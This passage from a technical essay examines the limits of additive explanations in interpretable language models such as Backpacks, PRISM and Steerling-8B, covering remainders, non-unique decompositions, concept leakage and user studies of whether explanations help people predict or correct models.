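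An edit that holds the remainder fixed can't confirm this, because the logit would drop by the calculated contribution of any vector we chose. If we delete "gardening" and keep the remainder at (−7, 6), the logit drops by exactly 9. If we recompute the remainder after the deletion, it becomes the whole hidden state, (3, 4), and the logit is 5 again. Ley and colleagues specify that they hold the remainder constant when they remove or amplify a prototype in PRISM, and edits to the concept activations in Steerling-8B need the same condition.

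The best reply is that these models don't use random vectors. PRISM's training keeps the remainder short and pulls the prototypes towards real hidden states. In the larger training runs, the similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state averaged between about 0.94 and 1.00. Ley and colleagues also treat a large remainder as a warning that the model uses something the prototypes don't capture.

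A small remainder doesn't by itself show that the parts explain a prediction. In a space with 768 dimensions, almost any 768 random vectors can be scaled and added to give any hidden state with no remainder. A small remainder is therefore better evidence when only a few parts are active, and someone still has to check what those parts mean. Backpacks and neural additive models have no remainder, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

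### Several exact sums for one prediction

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, $x_1x_2$, and the input is (2, 3). There are many ways to divide the output of 6 between them:

| How to write the output | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ with a weight of 3, taken from $x_2$ | 6 | 0 |
| $x_2$ with a weight of 2, taken from $x_1$ | 0 | 6 |
| The average of these two | 3 | 3 |

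With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 3 and 3. More generally, if a network's output is $W(x)\,x$, then $(W(x)+M)\,x$ gives the same output for every matrix $M$ with $Mx = 0$, so the output can be written as infinitely many exact sums.

B-cos networks have this problem too. As an earlier example showed, the built-in contributions and input times gradient can split a B-cos unit's output differently, although both add up to it exactly. Input times gradient adds up exactly for every smooth function whose output grows by the same factor when the whole input is scaled up.

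Böhle and colleagues can reply that their $W(x)$ isn't arbitrary, because it is the product of the matrices that the layers apply when the network makes its prediction. This is a reason to prefer it if we want to know how a particular network calculated a score. But one network could compute $x_1x_2$ by using $x_2$ as a weight on $x_1$, and another by using $x_1$ as a weight on $x_2$. Their outputs would be the same for every input, but their explanations would be opposite. If we want to know what the output depends on, a single term for the pair is more accurate than any of the splits in the table. Neural additive models can include such terms, but attention mixes too many words at once for this to be practical.

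PRISM has a different kind of ambiguity. Its largest version has 16,384 prototypes, while its hidden states have only about 1,600 numbers, so many combinations of prototypes can give the same hidden state. For example, (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), and it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The similarity rule always picks the same prototypes for the same hidden state, which makes the explanation reproducible, but a different rule could have picked others. (Correlated features leave a similar choice open in neural additive models.)

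### Contributions to a single logit

As the CEO example showed, probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If we add the same vector $u$ to every row of the output matrix, a part with vector $v$ contributes an extra $v^\top u$ to every token's logit. This changes the parts' contributions without changing the model's predictions.

This affects how Guide Labs and the PRISM team measure how much of a prediction their parts cover. In the earlier example of a bread recipe, concepts contributed 4.8 to the logit of "oven" and the remainder contributed 0.7, so concept contribution was 87%. Suppose $u$ adds 3 to the remainder's contribution to every token and leaves the concepts' contribution unchanged. (Such a $u$ exists unless the remainder is a combination of the active concept vectors.) Every probability stays the same, but concept contribution falls to 4.8 / 8.5, or 56%.

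Differences between logits don't have this problem, because the extra amount cancels. For example, sense 10 of "nurse" in Hewitt's Backpack gives "She" a score 25.0 points higher than "himself", and that gap affects predictions even though neither score means anything by itself.

Comparing two words' logits also shows when a small remainder decides which word is ahead. Suppose the named parts contribute 9.0 to "Paris" and 9.1 to "Lyon", while the remainder adds 0.6 to "Paris" and subtracts 0.4 from "Lyon". The logits are then 9.6 and 8.7, which gives "Paris" 71% of the two words' combined probability. The named parts supply 94% of the logit for "Paris", but without the remainder "Lyon" would be ahead.

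The drawback is that someone has to choose the alternative word, and the choice can change the result. If a part adds 2 to "she", 0 to "he" and 3 to "they", it favours "she" over "he" but "they" over "she". We could instead subtract each part's average contribution over the whole vocabulary, but most of the words in that average were never plausible. It seems better to name the alternative, as Wang and colleagues did when they asked why a model preferred "herself" to "himself".

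### What sets the weights

In the earlier "river bank" example, "flooded" got 93% of the probability, with a weight of 0.9 on sense 2 of "river" and 0.1 on sense 2 of "bank". If the transformer had swapped these weights, "loan" would have got 93% instead, with the same sense vectors. The sum doesn't show how the model determined that "bank" meant a riverbank.

A Backpack's sum doesn't explain how its weights were computed, which is a large omission. In the biggest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained, the transformer that computes the weights has 124 million of the model's 170 million parameters. Similarly, the sum doesn't explain how all the layers of a B-cos network produce $W(x)$, or how a prototype classifier's encoder produces the similarities.

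In an extreme case, any opaque program that decides on loans could express its decision as a sum of two fixed parts, "approve" and "refuse", with computed weights such as 0.9 and 0.1. Both parts are readable and mean the same thing for every applicant, and the sum leaves no remainder, but the explanation only restates the decision.

Defenders can reply that real designs have more informative parts, which narrow the question. A Backpack's sum lets us ask why sense 2 of "river" got a weight of 0.9, which is more specific than asking why the model wrote "flooded". Because a network computes that weight, we can apply a post-hoc method to it, or change the text and see how the weight changes. This is useful, but it relies on the methods that built-in sums were meant to replace.

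### Sums with thousands of terms

On a text of 512 tokens, a Backpack with 16 senses per word can make a confident prediction even if all 8,192 contributions are tiny. Suppose each contribution randomly raises or lowers the difference between two logits by 0.05. Their sum will typically be about 4.5 away from zero (0.05 × √8,192), which makes one token about 90 times as likely as the other. Any ten contributions would account for at most 0.5 of that difference. When Sun and Hewitt's Chinese Backpack completed an idiom, its prediction also came from many small contributions.

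Large contributions can also cancel. If the positive ones add up to 52 and the negative ones to −50, the total is only 2, and a list of the ten largest positive contributions is misleading.

Grouping the terms shortens the sum and keeps it exact. Adding up the 16 contributions of each word leaves 512 terms, and adding up the words in each sentence might leave 20. However, a word whose senses contribute +30 and −30 would seem to have no effect, even though changing one of those senses could reverse the prediction. Reporting the positive and negative totals for each group would reveal the cancellation.

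PRISM and Steerling-8B limit the number of terms in advance, but the 32 prototypes of the largest PRISM model or the 160 concepts of Steerling-8B are still a lot to read for one token.

### Labels that describe only part of a variable

A variable with a human-readable label may carry information that the label doesn't describe, which researchers call *concept leakage*. They first studied it in concept bottleneck models, the older classifiers on which Steerling-8B's design is based. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels.

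In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that the estimated probability of a concept can carry information about more than that concept. They trained one network to estimate the probabilities of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from images of handwritten digits. They then trained a second network to predict whether the digit was odd or even from those two probabilities alone. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true labels for both concepts were always "no" and couldn't help with the prediction. The second network was right 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the probabilities carried information only about the two concepts.

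The second network could do this because the probabilities also reflect how much each image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 might get a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than a 0 does, and such differences help identify the digit. Someone who inspected the model would find that its predictions depend on "is a 4" and "is a 5", and might wrongly conclude that 4s and 5s matter for the task.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's variable for it, and $Y$ the correct answer to the task. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Leakage occurs when

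$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j),$$

so the variable reveals more than its label about either the answer or another concept. In the digit experiment, $I(C_i;Y)$ is zero, because the true label is always "no".

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent concepts, and the task was to tell whether at least two were present. A network that received the true labels of only two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. A model that learned those two concepts and the task together reached 0.999, because it also encoded information about the missing concept in the variables for the other two. Each of those variables predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected if it encoded only its own concept.

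Several natural precautions failed:

- **Learning the concepts before the task.** According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), earlier work had found leakage in models that learn both together. The digit experiment shows that it also happens when the concepts come first.
- **Adding a variable without a label.** It didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the labelled ones.
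- **Removing correlations between variables.** Each concept was still predictable from the variables for the others. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent, like $Z$ and $|Z|$ in the discussion of neural additive models.
- **Using yes-or-no values instead of probabilities.** Even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

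Steerling-8B has unlabelled concepts and a penalty on correlations between the labelled and unlabelled parts, which resemble two of these precautions. Its activations are graded rather than yes-or-no. Mahinpei and colleagues experimented on small networks, so their results don't show how much information leaks in Steerling-8B. But the results are a good reason to check, for example by testing whether the activation of "sports" predicts gender better than the true "sports" label does.

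Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. No list of concepts covers everything, so a model limited to the listed ones will often be inaccurate. On a bird classification task with just 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unlabelled variables identified 73.3%, and it detected the 22 concepts about as well. It also responded well to corrections, in which a person supplied the true concepts. This required a training term that penalizes wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. Without that term, some leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections.

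He also compared the five largest weights that each model uses for a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the two models, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage trained from different random starting points. The leaky model therefore seems to use the labelled concepts in the normal way. But this comparison leaves out the many smaller weights on the 500 unlabelled variables, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that together they have a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the resulting explanations are partial, and asks why anyone would prefer a less accurate model. That is a good argument for using the leaky model, but it doesn't explain what the unlabelled variables contributed.

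### Whether people predict or correct additive models better

Even a complete sum with correct labels may not help the person who reads it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with linear regression, the simplest additive model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

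In the first two experiments, participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the mistake less than those who couldn't.

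In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but only among people who didn't get a message pointing out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also made the worst price estimates, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

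The number of terms in an explanation doesn't always affect how well people can use it. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

The apartment experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with participants who had no special training. The researchers also point out that the coefficients helped them design the study, because they could see that the model would overprice extra bathrooms. This would have been harder to discover with an opaque model. Coefficients may therefore be more useful to experts looking for a model's weaknesses than to people who use its predictions.

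However, experts miss things too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model of who earned more than $50,000, trained on census data with deliberately planted problems. Six of them had an additive model with a graph for each feature, and five had SHAP explanations of a model made of boosted decision trees. These counts combine both groups:

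| Problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to make predictions about today | 10 of 11 |

The replaced ages cause a spike in the predictions at 38, much like the dip that average values caused in Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care model. The graphs can reveal such a problem, but most participants didn't find it.

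Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Respondents tended to favour deploying the model even when shown manipulated explanations that made no sense, although the more experienced ones did this less. Rich Caruana, who helped develop EBMs, co-wrote the paper, so this criticism comes partly from people who build additive models.

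There seem to be no comparable experiments with Backpacks, PRISM or Steerling-8B. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate B-cos explanations of text classifiers, but not to predict or correct the classifiers' answers.

### What the designers promise

Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture is inherently interpretable, and they avoid many of these objections by offering only guarantees about edits. Someone can turn down a sense that favours "he" over "she" without knowing what sets its weight or having a complete label for it.

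Hewitt and colleagues add that the value of these guarantees depends on how specialized the senses are. When Skianis and colleagues deleted the most gendered sense of each profession, most of the bias remained.

Guide Labs calls its model inherently interpretable, but Madsen and colleagues define this as a "targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries". The queries cover which input words affected the output, which concepts contributed to it and which training texts resemble it. Madsen and colleagues classify leakage (their example is a "sports" variable that also encodes gender) as a failure of the variable's label, not of its contribution.

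People usually ask about topics rather than variables, so an exact sum can leave their question unanswered. Suppose an employer uses such a model to write references and wants to know whether gender affects them. The contribution of the concept labelled "gender" is not enough to tell, because it leaves out any information about gender in "sports", in the unlabelled concepts and in the remainder. To find out, someone would have to change the names and pronouns in the prompts and compare the references.
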